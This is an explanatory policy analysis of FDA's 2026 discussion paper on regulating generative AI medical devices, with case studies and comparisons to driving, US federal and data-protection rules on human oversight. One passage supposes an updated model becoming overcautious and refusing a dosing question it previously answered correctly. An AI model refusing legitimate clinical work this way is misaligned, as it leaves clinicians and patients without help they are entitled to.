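On August 18, 2026, FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper with 26 questions, and took comments until October 19. FDA states on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper sets no requirements for manufacturers. FDA also does not address whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

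Formal policy may take years. The law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI led to an action plan in 2021 and to key guidance only years later. Meanwhile, FDA authorised its first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had given it specific power to do so. Manufacturers may therefore learn what FDA will accept from individual clearances before any guidance appears.

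The paper covers only generative software that is a medical device, and FDA does not explain which functions qualify. FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most do not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive.

### The two axes

The two axes of FDA's framework are what a function does and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis. The right-hand column below applies them to the imaginary sepsis assistant.

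| What the function does | FDA's example | A sepsis assistant that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | A risk score for a future cardiovascular event | Summarises the last day's test results |
| Directs someone to act | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care | Tells the nurse to call the response team |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders, with a clinician supervising | Prepares an antibiotic order for a doctor to approve |
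| Acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders the antibiotics |

The second axis runs from limited to severe consequences. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, gives several of the FDA paper's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to the hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust a daily insulin dose, ranks high even though the software only gives information. Among actions software takes by itself, FDA considers prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

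FDA treats "directing" as a matter of degree. An answer becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not necessarily make it less directive. A conversation can also become more directive as it goes on, so FDA is considering whether to assess the whole course it might realistically take. For example, the sepsis assistant might begin by explaining a lactate result and, five questions later, tell the nurse that antibiotics can wait until morning.

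The supervision a system needs also depends on who uses it. Patients may be less able than doctors to recognise a wrong answer, and generalists less able than specialists. FDA also singles out measurements, because users often have no way to check them. A nurse may act on a wrong blood pressure reading even though it comes with no recommendation.

FDA counts two kinds of error in software that tells people when to seek more care, missing people who need it and referring people who don't. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but it would also send many people who didn't need emergency care.

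The framework resembles the standard method for assessing medical device risk, which considers the likelihood and severity of harm. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) draws this comparison and reasons that harm becomes more likely as software becomes more independent, because there is less oversight. This is partly right, but it assumes that the supervisor catches mistakes. Suppose ten of every 1,000 antibiotic orders that an agent prepares are dangerous. A doctor who stops 83% of them, as the London intensive-care doctors did with unsafe doses, lets about two through. A doctor who corrects only 34%, like the physicians in the dermatology study, lets about seven through. Those experiments involved different tasks, but they show why a product that counts as supervised could be almost as dangerous as an autonomous one on a busy ward.

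### An exam, then a test in practice

FDA concedes that testing every possible input may be unreasonable. It is considering an approach loosely based on the training of doctors, who qualify without having seen every possible case. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, reports a similar proposal by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard, who want generative AI health tools to undergo regular assessment and supervised practice. Google has an interest in how FDA regulates these tools, but the proposal may still be sound.

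The first part is benchmarking, which means running the software on standard sets of test cases. FDA lists ten areas to test and would choose among them according to the product's purpose and risk:

- **Safety.** Does the assistant recognise an emergency, stay within its purpose and admit when it is unsure? Testers would try to trick it into leaving its role. They would also mark it down for refusing reasonable questions.
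- **Clinical skill.** This includes medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations and communication. For instance, a tester might include a body weight that cannot be right and see whether the assistant notices.
- **Consistency.** Testers would repeat and reword questions, and compare results across groups of patients, accents and levels of literacy.
- **Conduct of agents.** Does an agent plan safely, notice when another piece of software has failed and stop for a person before an irreversible action?

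The manufacturer would have to test the finished product as people will use it, not just the underlying model. That is sensible, because instructions, data sources and screen design can all change what a user sees. FDA also wants the graders of the answers, whether human experts or another language model, to be independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer.

A model may have seen the questions in a public test set during training, or the set may be too easy to distinguish good products from better ones. The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain secret test sets to evaluate products.

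The second part is clinical confirmation, for which FDA describes five methods. In increasing order of rigour and patient exposure, they are:

1. running the software on real patients' past data;
2. a silent trial on live cases;
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients;
4. having clinicians judge the software's handling of real cases;
5. a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

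FDA would not require a prospective study for every product, which gives manufacturers some room to match the test to the risk. But the paper does not specify which method each part of the grid would require or how many cases a test needs.

The number of cases matters a great deal when errors are rare. If software handles *n* representative cases without a dangerous error, the upper end of a 95% confidence limit for the true error rate is roughly:

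highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ n

A sepsis assistant that answered 300 test questions without a dangerous mistake could still make one in up to 1% of its answers. Even this limit holds only if the test questions resemble the ones nurses will ask.

FDA also asks what the software should be compared with. It suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or, as Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports, "a median clinician in practice". Depending on the intended use, the test might measure the clinician and software together. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the software could also be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, such as a delayed specialist review or no treatment.

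The result of this last comparison depends on the setting. An assistant that is slightly worse than a specialist could help patients at a clinic where the nearest specialist has a three-month waiting list, but harm them at a hospital with a specialist on site. If the FDA authorised the product based on the comparison at the clinic, the label would need to rule out use at the hospital, or at least include a warning about what the evidence covers.

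In Lenz's view, the new terms "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" describe the verification and validation that device makers already do. She argues that FDA should first have explained how a manufacturer defines acceptable performance for software with variable outputs, since a test has no clear pass mark without that definition.

### Should monitoring replace some of the testing?

FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Under the monitoring it describes, the manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks at intervals and after changes, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and look for drift.

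Innolitics argues strongly for this exchange. A study before launch tests one version of the software on one population, whereas monitoring continues and can reveal unforeseen failures. Studies also cost money before a company has any sales. Innolitics sells the engineering work that such monitoring would need, but it makes a good point about the limits of a single study. The results for Epic's sepsis model at different hospitals support it.

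Patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Suppose a chat assistant gives 2,000 answers a month and one in 500 is dangerous, or four a month. If clinicians review a random 5% of the answers and recognise every dangerous one they see, they have a 19% chance of finding any in the first month. After six months the chance is 71%, but by then the assistant has given 24 dangerous answers.

Reviewers could do better by focusing on urgent topics or on conversations after which a patient's condition worsened. FDA also asks whether other software could supervise the assistant. That software could check every answer, but someone would have to test it, and it may miss the same errors as the assistant if the two are built on similar models.

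The monitoring ideas may also require new legal powers, according to Lenz. She says existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after launch to resolve some questions about effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the agency's device center has been reluctant to allow this. Unless FDA can quickly suspend a product that fails, it would give up certainty without gaining much control.

The exchange makes most sense where errors show up quickly, do little lasting harm and can be corrected in time. Advice on a mild rash might qualify if the software reliably recognises more serious rashes. An agent that decides which septic patients get antibiotics would be unsuitable, because a delay can be fatal and the hospital may never connect a death to the software.

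### When the supplier changes the underlying model

Many generative products use a foundation model, a general-purpose AI system that another company has trained. A medical device that relies on one can change without its manufacturer doing anything. If the supplier updates its model overnight to make it more cautious, the sepsis assistant may refuse a dosing question that it answered correctly the day before, and neither the manufacturer nor the hospital may know why.

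FDA is considering several levels of control for updates, from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before the update goes live. A change control plan could cover some updates, but Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that such plans are an awkward fit for generative systems, because a manufacturer can't easily describe in advance a model that its supplier has not yet built.

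The more practical safeguard is to repeat the original benchmarks after each update and compare the results. Innolitics has proposed doing this every night, which could catch a change the supplier did not announce, although the test can detect only the kinds of failure its questions cover. Innolitics also advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes. A fixed version gives the manufacturer time to test, but only while the supplier keeps running it.

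FDA also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on their models. The file might cover the training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups and commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file in their applications without seeing it. FDA would not be approving the model for any medical use by accepting the file, and each manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

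The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose. A hospital has even less influence over them, since it usually has no contract with them. But it can require the manufacturer to name the model version in use, announce each change and share the results of the repeated tests.

### Where an agent should stop for a person

An agent's errors can compound over a task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete a 10-step task without a mistake about 90% of the time, and a 20-step task about 82% of the time. One wrong step can also cause errors in later steps. In a hospital, an agent that reads the wrong patient's blood count may then choose a treatment that suits that patient rather than the one being treated.

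The FDA's benchmark for agents includes human checkpoints before irreversible actions. For the sepsis assistant, this might mean it could collect results and prepare an order, but a doctor would have to approve the antibiotic. The hospital can cancel a mistaken blood test order fairly easily, but it cannot take back a dose the patient has received.

Asking for approval at every step would probably be worse. A doctor who has clicked "approve" 40 times in a shift may not read the next request carefully, and it could be an important one. A good checkpoint shows the patient's name, the results the agent used, their times, and anything missing, so the doctor has something to verify.

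FDA will never review some agents. Those that write notes, contact patients or coordinate appointments, for example, may not be medical devices. An agent is more likely to be a device if it controls another device or takes a clinically significant action. Hospital staff could find this boundary hard to recognize, since a scheduling agent that delays a patient's appointment by a month may have made a clinical decision without anyone intending it to.

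### What industry, clinicians and patients want

FDA received more than 500 comments, and according to RAPS's *GenAI* they offered a wide variety of advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents manufacturers, model suppliers and some health systems, supports the two axes but wants clear criteria for placing products on them. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it warns that two manufacturers could classify similar products differently. It also worries that sharp boundaries could lead a company to design its product to stay just inside a category instead of making it safer. The criticism is fair, and FDA's unclear treatment of "time-critical" software shows how such a problem can persist even in final guidance.

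The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This seems right, because a doctor who passes a difficult exam can usually be trusted with easier questions, but a language model may answer the difficult ones correctly and fail on an easy one with unusual wording.

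The Chamber argues that FDA should not presume a tool is riskier just because patients use it, and should instead consider whether something protects the patient between the output and the decision. A tool that suggests questions for the next appointment is safer than one that changes tonight's insulin dose. But many patients will use the software because they cannot get an appointment, so a manufacturer should have to show that the protection exists in practice.

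Health care providers are more concerned about who is responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that these companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

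The providers have a strong case for blaming the manufacturer for faults in the model itself, because a hospital cannot inspect the training data or stop the supplier from changing the software. Their case is weaker on staffing and workflow, because the hospital has information about these that the manufacturer lacks. If a hospital gives one doctor responsibility for approving the orders of six agents, it should not be able to blame the manufacturer alone when that doctor misses an error.

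The patients who asked for stronger reporting in FDA's 2025 consultation would have reason to object to a lighter test before launch, unless monitoring after launch were much better than today's patchy incident reports.

### What the UK is considering

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, set up an independent commission on AI in health care, which published its recommendations on September 10, 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the main idea to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, then receive a fuller authorisation once it had shown it was safe in real use.

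The commission also recommends continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information on each device, and stronger enforcement powers. The government and MHRA have promised a formal response.

The February minutes of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) record a discussion of a theoretical "earned autonomy" model for agents. Patient Safety Learning, relaying a Health Service Journal report, describes a paper proposing controls based on how independently an agent acts. Commissioners advised that agents should prove their ability over time before taking on riskier work, as human professionals do.

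Comparing software to a junior doctor overlooks differences between hospitals. A junior doctor who moves to another hospital can notice that the laboratory is slower and adapt, but software that was given autonomy because it performed well at the first hospital may carry on as before. According to HTN, a staged route might begin with health care providers that can show they are ready for AI. Those providers are likely to have better data and more staff than later adopters, so success there would justify less supervision at similar hospitals but not necessarily elsewhere.

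The commission heard from more than 12,000 people. In separate workshops, 78 members of the public made accuracy their top priority and considered human oversight a critical condition. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which supplied the commission's research, said the real test would be whether the health service had the capacity and skills to monitor AI.

### An eye test that works without a specialist

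In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI diagnostic system it had allowed on the market. IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, without a specialist reading the images first.

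The evidence came from a prospective trial (Abràmoff et al., 2018) whose lead author founded the company. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Existing staff with no experience of eye photography operated the system after four hours of training. An independent reading centre examined more detailed images of the same eyes, taken by certified photographers, to establish who had the disease.

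The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%. It could produce a result for 96.1% of participants. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could have been somewhat below the 85% target.

This is good evidence for removing the specialist because the trial tested the software in the kind of office, and with the kind of staff, that would use it. FDA also authorised the software only for use with a specified camera, in adults aged 22 and over who had diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Errors also have limited consequences, since a false alarm leads to an eye examination and most missed cases progress slowly enough for a later test to find them.

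The result would transfer fairly well to another primary care office with the same camera and similar patients. About 24% of the trial's participants had the disease, so roughly 75% of positive results would be correct. In an office where 10% of patients have it, only about 51% would be correct. The benefit also depends on access to a specialist after a positive result. The trial provides little evidence about patients who already have retinopathy or about other cameras.

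### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah instead planned to reduce supervision while the software was in use. In January 2026, the state announced an agreement with Doctronic that temporarily relaxed state rules to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The agreement covered about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions and excluded controlled drugs. Patients needed an existing prescription, so a clinician had already chosen the medicine.

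Under the announced terms, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system could renew prescriptions in that class without a physician's prior approval, but would refer uncertain cases to a physician.

Politico reported that before the launch, the company gave the state a comparison of its AI with doctors in 500 urgent care cases. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them, or all but four. This is encouraging evidence of general ability, but urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. A prescription renewal can go wrong because the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last blood test, or because another doctor has prescribed a drug that interacts with this one. The system may miss either problem if it relies on the patient to mention it.

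The 250 reviews are more relevant, but they are too few to detect rare errors. If physicians found no dangerous renewal among them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Software that made a dangerous error in 1% of renewals would have about an 8% chance of making none in 250. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free cases in each class.

A physician who sees the AI's decision first may also approve it too readily, which would make the system look more accurate than it is. The state could reduce this problem by having some physicians decide on the renewal before they see the system's answer. It could also require more reviews for more dangerous medicines, since mistakenly renewing an allergy tablet does much less harm than mistakenly renewing a blood thinner.

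Even a good result in Utah might not transfer to other settings. A clinic with the patient's full record can supply recent laboratory results, but an online service elsewhere may have only a list of medicines. Before removing physician review in a new setting, a regulator should know how often the system had the information needed for a safe renewal.

### A supervised insulin tool

The FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin tool (K253281) on December 23, 2025, through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Innolitics, a language model talks to the patient, but a fixed protocol governs the treatment and a clinician supervises.

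This design removes much of the difficulty of an open-ended system. A tester can check the dosing rules exhaustively because the same numbers always give the same answer. The model could still make errors in the conversation, such as mistaking a glucose reading of 113 for 130 or failing to recognise a patient's description of dangerously low blood sugar. A screen that repeats the number back to the patient would catch some of these mistakes.

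A trial two years before UpDoc's clearance provides some evidence for the general approach. Nayak and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to standard care or to a voice assistant that adjusted their insulin under a prescribed protocol. After eight weeks, 81% of those with the assistant had reached their blood sugar goal, compared with 25% of those receiving standard care. The trial was far too small to measure rare, dangerous errors.

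The clearance therefore supports using a narrow product under supervision, but gives little reason to let a language model choose insulin doses itself. The product should also work at other clinics that set suitable limits for each patient and have someone respond when the tool reports a problem. A clinic that leaves those reports unread over a weekend would be using the same software with much less supervision.

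| | Eye test | Prescription renewals | Insulin tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people supervise | No specialist reads the images before the result | Physicians review the first 250 in each class | A clinician supervises the treatment |
| What limits the risk | One disease, one camera, no previous diagnosis | Existing prescriptions, no controlled drugs | Fixed dosing rules |
| Main evidence | Prospective trial at ten sites | 500 urgent care cases, then the reviews | Equivalence to an existing product |
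| What could fail elsewhere | Different patients or camera, no specialist to refer to | Missing records or recent test results | Nobody responds to a warning |

A hospital that wanted its sepsis agent to order antibiotics without approval could use a method from each case. It could restrict the agent to one group of patients and one antibiotic protocol, compare its orders with those of doctors who had not seen them, and run a prospective trial on the wards where it would work. But septic patients can deteriorate within hours, so the hospital would need much stronger evidence than Utah required for renewals. Until then, the agent could prepare each order for a doctor to approve, which would keep most of the time savings at a much lower risk.

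## How do regulators outside medicine tie oversight to the setting?

Rules for automated driving tie oversight most closely to the setting. The manufacturer must declare where and when its system may drive, and the vehicle can check many of those conditions itself. US federal agencies judge each use of AI separately, mostly relying on their own assessments. European and British data protection law covers decisions about individuals, and how it applies depends on how much of each decision a person actually made.

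### The conditions in which a car may drive itself

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The setting is the operational design domain, meaning the specific conditions in which the system is meant to work. The law firm analysis Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists what the draft required manufacturers to describe:

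- geographic limits;
- road types, road conditions and speed limits;
- weather and lighting;
- other road users and traffic.

A manufacturer might declare that its vehicle can drive itself only on motorways in one country, at up to 100 km/h, in daylight and without snow. That is far more specific than "adult hospital patients". The vehicle can also enforce much of this restriction, because it detects its position and speed and can keep self-driving switched off on the wrong road.

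This only works for conditions the vehicle can detect. If its sensors cannot recognise black ice, a ban on icy roads is just an instruction to the owner, much like a line on a medical device label.

### How quickly drivers take back control

In some automated vehicles, a person must take over when the car leaves the conditions its system was designed for. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver must stay seated and belted, and the system monitors signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movements.

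Before the car reaches the end of its domain, such as a motorway exit, it issues a transition demand, a warning that the driver must take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually by slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, but can act sooner if there is a severe fault.

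Ten seconds is enough time for most drivers to take over. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, but many of the experiments used urgent situations, in which people reacted faster. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) gave 26 drivers in a simulator non-urgent requests to take over, and the drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6 seconds for those who were reading.

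Drivers can also take the wheel before they are able to drive well. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed up to about 40 seconds to stabilise their control of the car. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and more than 900 metres in 26.

The regulation requires the car to do something safer than carrying on if the driver does not respond, so it does not rely on every driver reacting quickly. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but less dangerous than continuing with nobody in control. A rule that a clinician must assess every sepsis alert within 15 minutes has no such fallback unless the hospital adds one.

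The 2026 regulation covers vehicles that may have no driver to hand over to, so the system needs its own fallback. Negotiators were still amending the fallback and data-recording requirements in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

### Who is responsible for a self-driving car

National law decides who the responsible human is. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, who need not be in the vehicle but must be able to switch it off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The law also allows driverless vehicles only in operating areas that the responsible state authority has approved, so the authority considers the particular place as well as the product. Neither FDA nor the AI Act requires a public authority to assess a hospital ward in this way.

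Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". This person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is in control, but must take over after a transition demand. The immunity deals with one of Ben Green's objections to human oversight, that the person nearest the system takes the blame for faults they could not prevent. The government planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

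### Testing and monitoring of driving systems

Manufacturers must test their systems in simulations, on tracks and on real roads, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. They use the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Simulation lets them repeat rare events, such as a child running out from behind a bus, without endangering anyone. Its value depends on how realistic the simulated child, bus and sensors are. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible.

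Under the draft that Sidley describes, the manufacturer must monitor the system in use after approval, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and update its account of the hazards with what it learns. Monitoring a car is easier than monitoring a sepsis alert because a car can record its own speed, position and braking, and a collision is usually obvious. A near miss is harder to find if the system did not detect the danger.

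Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US have endorsed the rules, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Endorsement alone does not allow the vehicles onto every road, because national or local authorities still largely control traffic law and permission to operate.

### What US agencies must do for "high-impact" AI

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the main government-wide policy for US agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era policy that had separate categories for AI affecting people's rights and AI affecting their safety.

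The memorandum's strictest rules apply to high-impact AI. The National Law Review describes this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as rights, privacy or safety. An agency applies this definition to each use, so the same language model could be high-impact when it helps decide benefit claims but not when it summarises meetings.

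Agencies must do the following for each high-impact use:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results they expect in real use;
- assess its purpose, benefits and likely effects, and update the assessment during use;
- monitor its performance and look for harm;
- train the people who operate it to interpret its output and manage the risks;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
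- offer affected people a remedy or an appeal;
- take account of feedback from users and the public.

An agency that cannot see inside a vendor's model still has to test it, for instance by submitting queries and examining the answers. If a high-impact system does not meet the requirements, the agency must stop or pause it.

M-25-21 would impose duties on some hospitals that ordinary US device law does not. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs its own hospitals, and the memorandum presumes that AI for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment is high-impact. The department would presumably have to test a sepsis alert used in its hospitals, train staff to use it and monitor it. A private hospital using the same alert would have none of these duties under the memorandum.

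The memorandum does not specify how many cases to test or what accuracy is acceptable, so even a brief check on old records might count as testing. It also does not specify how many people must be on duty.

### Waivers and compliance

Agencies had 365 days, until early April 2026, to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, for example if meeting a requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations or increase the overall risk to safety or rights. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish them.

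Publication is a useful check because chief AI officers are also responsible for promoting AI, which gives them some reason to approve waivers. Some agencies add their own safeguards. According to its compliance plan, the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, has a board chaired by its director evaluate waiver requests. The National Archives allows waivers only in exceptional circumstances and with a written determination.

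Few agencies seem to have used waivers. FedScoop, which covers government technology, found that most agencies' lists of AI uses did not mention waivers, while a few agencies listed them as an option but never used one. In a rare exception, the Energy Department waived an independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the review was apparently not required because the department had classified the tool as not high-impact.

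This is weak evidence of good compliance, because agencies may instead be classifying systems as not high-impact. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* explains that an agency can rebut the presumption that a hiring tool is high-impact if the output is not a principal basis for the decision, but must notify its chief AI officer in writing. An agency could therefore avoid the required practices by describing a score as one factor among several, even if its hiring managers rarely look at the others.

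### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. All three exceptions require safeguards. For contract and consent, these include at least the right to obtain human intervention, give a point of view and contest the decision.

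*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU, is the leading case on whether an organisation can avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose how it weighted her data. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

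The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The national court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally lacked the information to do so.

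Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on the setting, although the article has no list of permitted conditions. Suppose a credit agency gives two banks the same score. One bank refuses nearly everyone below a threshold, while the other treats the score as a minor part of a full review. On the court's reasoning, the score is an automated decision in the first case but probably not in the second. The agency could acquire legal duties because of how banks use its scores, which it may not fully know.

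A high refusal rate does not prove that the score caused the refusals. Suppose loan officers refuse 95% of low-scoring applicants when they can see the score, and 65% of similar applicants when they can't. For every 100 low-scoring applicants, the score then accounts for about 30 refusals, and the officers would have refused the other 65 anyway. A bank could run this comparison on past applications, but Article 22 does not require it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the ruling depends heavily on the national court's factual finding.

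The judgment's reasoning could apply beyond credit. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that suggestions from other AI systems might count as decisions if they play a significant role, according to DataGuidance. A sepsis alert is less likely to count on a ward where nurses dismiss most of its warnings. An agent that ordered antibiotics by itself would be much more likely to qualify. It would also use health data, for which Article 22 sets stricter conditions.

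Article 22 of the GDPR does not require anyone to test whether human reviewers catch errors. The regulation's introductory text calls for appropriate statistical methods and measures to minimise errors, but enforcement often begins with a complaint. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained in October 2018, and the judgment came more than five years later.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider revision of digital rules. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A first draft compromise among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

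### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

In the UK, changes that took effect on February 5, 2026 allow organisations to make many solely automated decisions, defined as those with "no meaningful human involvement", if they provide safeguards. These include information about the decision and a way to challenge it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains this test in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should:

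- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- consider the relevant data and factors.

The person must review the decision before the organisation applies it, and should meet these criteria every time. Spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either. The ICO doesn't set a number of reviewers, unlike the AI Act for biometric matches, but it wants a record of how the person was involved.

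The ICO's research on recruitment shows why the regulator looks at how decisions are made in practice. Most employers it spoke to believed that their software only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers could not consistently show how they had stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores. In its case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager looks closely at the green ones but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person submits them.

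Reviewing applications properly takes time. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, the software marks 300 of them red and a fair review takes four minutes. A manager would need about 33 hours to read every application, but only about 13 to read the other 200. The employer bought the software largely to save those 20 hours.

An employer that does not want to spend time reviewing rejections can admit that they are automated and apply the legal safeguards instead. This is more honest than pretending a manager reviewed them. But a rejected candidate has to learn that the decision was automated and then contest it, so many mistakes will probably go uncorrected.

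The same weakness could affect a sepsis alert. The alert does not determine the care of patients it doesn't flag as long as nurses continue their normal checks on them, but a hospital that has dropped those checks has in effect let the software determine who gets screened.

The ICO expected to publish final guidance in winter 2026. The guidance will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The regulator also asked for evidence on AI agents by November 20, covering six themes, including accountability and automated decisions (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

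### What other AI systems can borrow

FDA's fourth criterion, M-25-21 and data protection law all ask how much a person relies on software, but they accept different evidence:

| Rule | Question about reliance | What mainly settles it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Can the professional avoid relying primarily on the recommendation? | The maker's intended use and what it discloses |
| M-25-21 | Is the output a principal basis for the decision? | The agency's own determination |
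| Article 22 after SCHUFA | Does the decision-maker draw strongly on the score? | What happens to people with low scores |
| UK data protection law | Is a person meaningfully involved? | How that person handles each case |

For other AI systems, the most useful evidence is of what people do, because it can show that an assigned reviewer isn't actually reviewing. Without access to the model's inner workings, a hospital could log whether nurses examined the patient before dismissing a sepsis alert, and a lender could compare decisions made with and without the score.

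Developers can also set operating limits like those for automated driving wherever software can measure the operating conditions. Sepsis alert software could withhold its score and notify staff when a patient has no recent blood count, and it could stay disabled on wards where the hospital has not tested it. If nobody opens an alert within five minutes, the software could contact a second nurse.

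Staffing is harder to enforce. The software can detect that nobody has responded to an alert, but not that the nurse who opened it is exhausted or looking after two other emergencies. Access to the staff rota would help a little, though it wouldn't show which of the nurses on shift are free. Even when the software detects a shortage, it cannot provide more nurses.

### What depends on the field

A self-driving car that leaves the conditions it was designed for can often stop, which usually reduces the danger. Patients remain at risk when a sepsis alert stops, so the hospital has to return to manual screening. An AI agent that pays invoices is more like the car, because it can usually hold a doubtful payment until morning.

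Appeals work best when a mistake can be corrected later. A bank can reconsider a loan the following week, and an employer can sometimes reopen an application. Septic shock requires immediate treatment, so a patient's right to challenge a decision afterwards cannot replace human oversight at the bedside.

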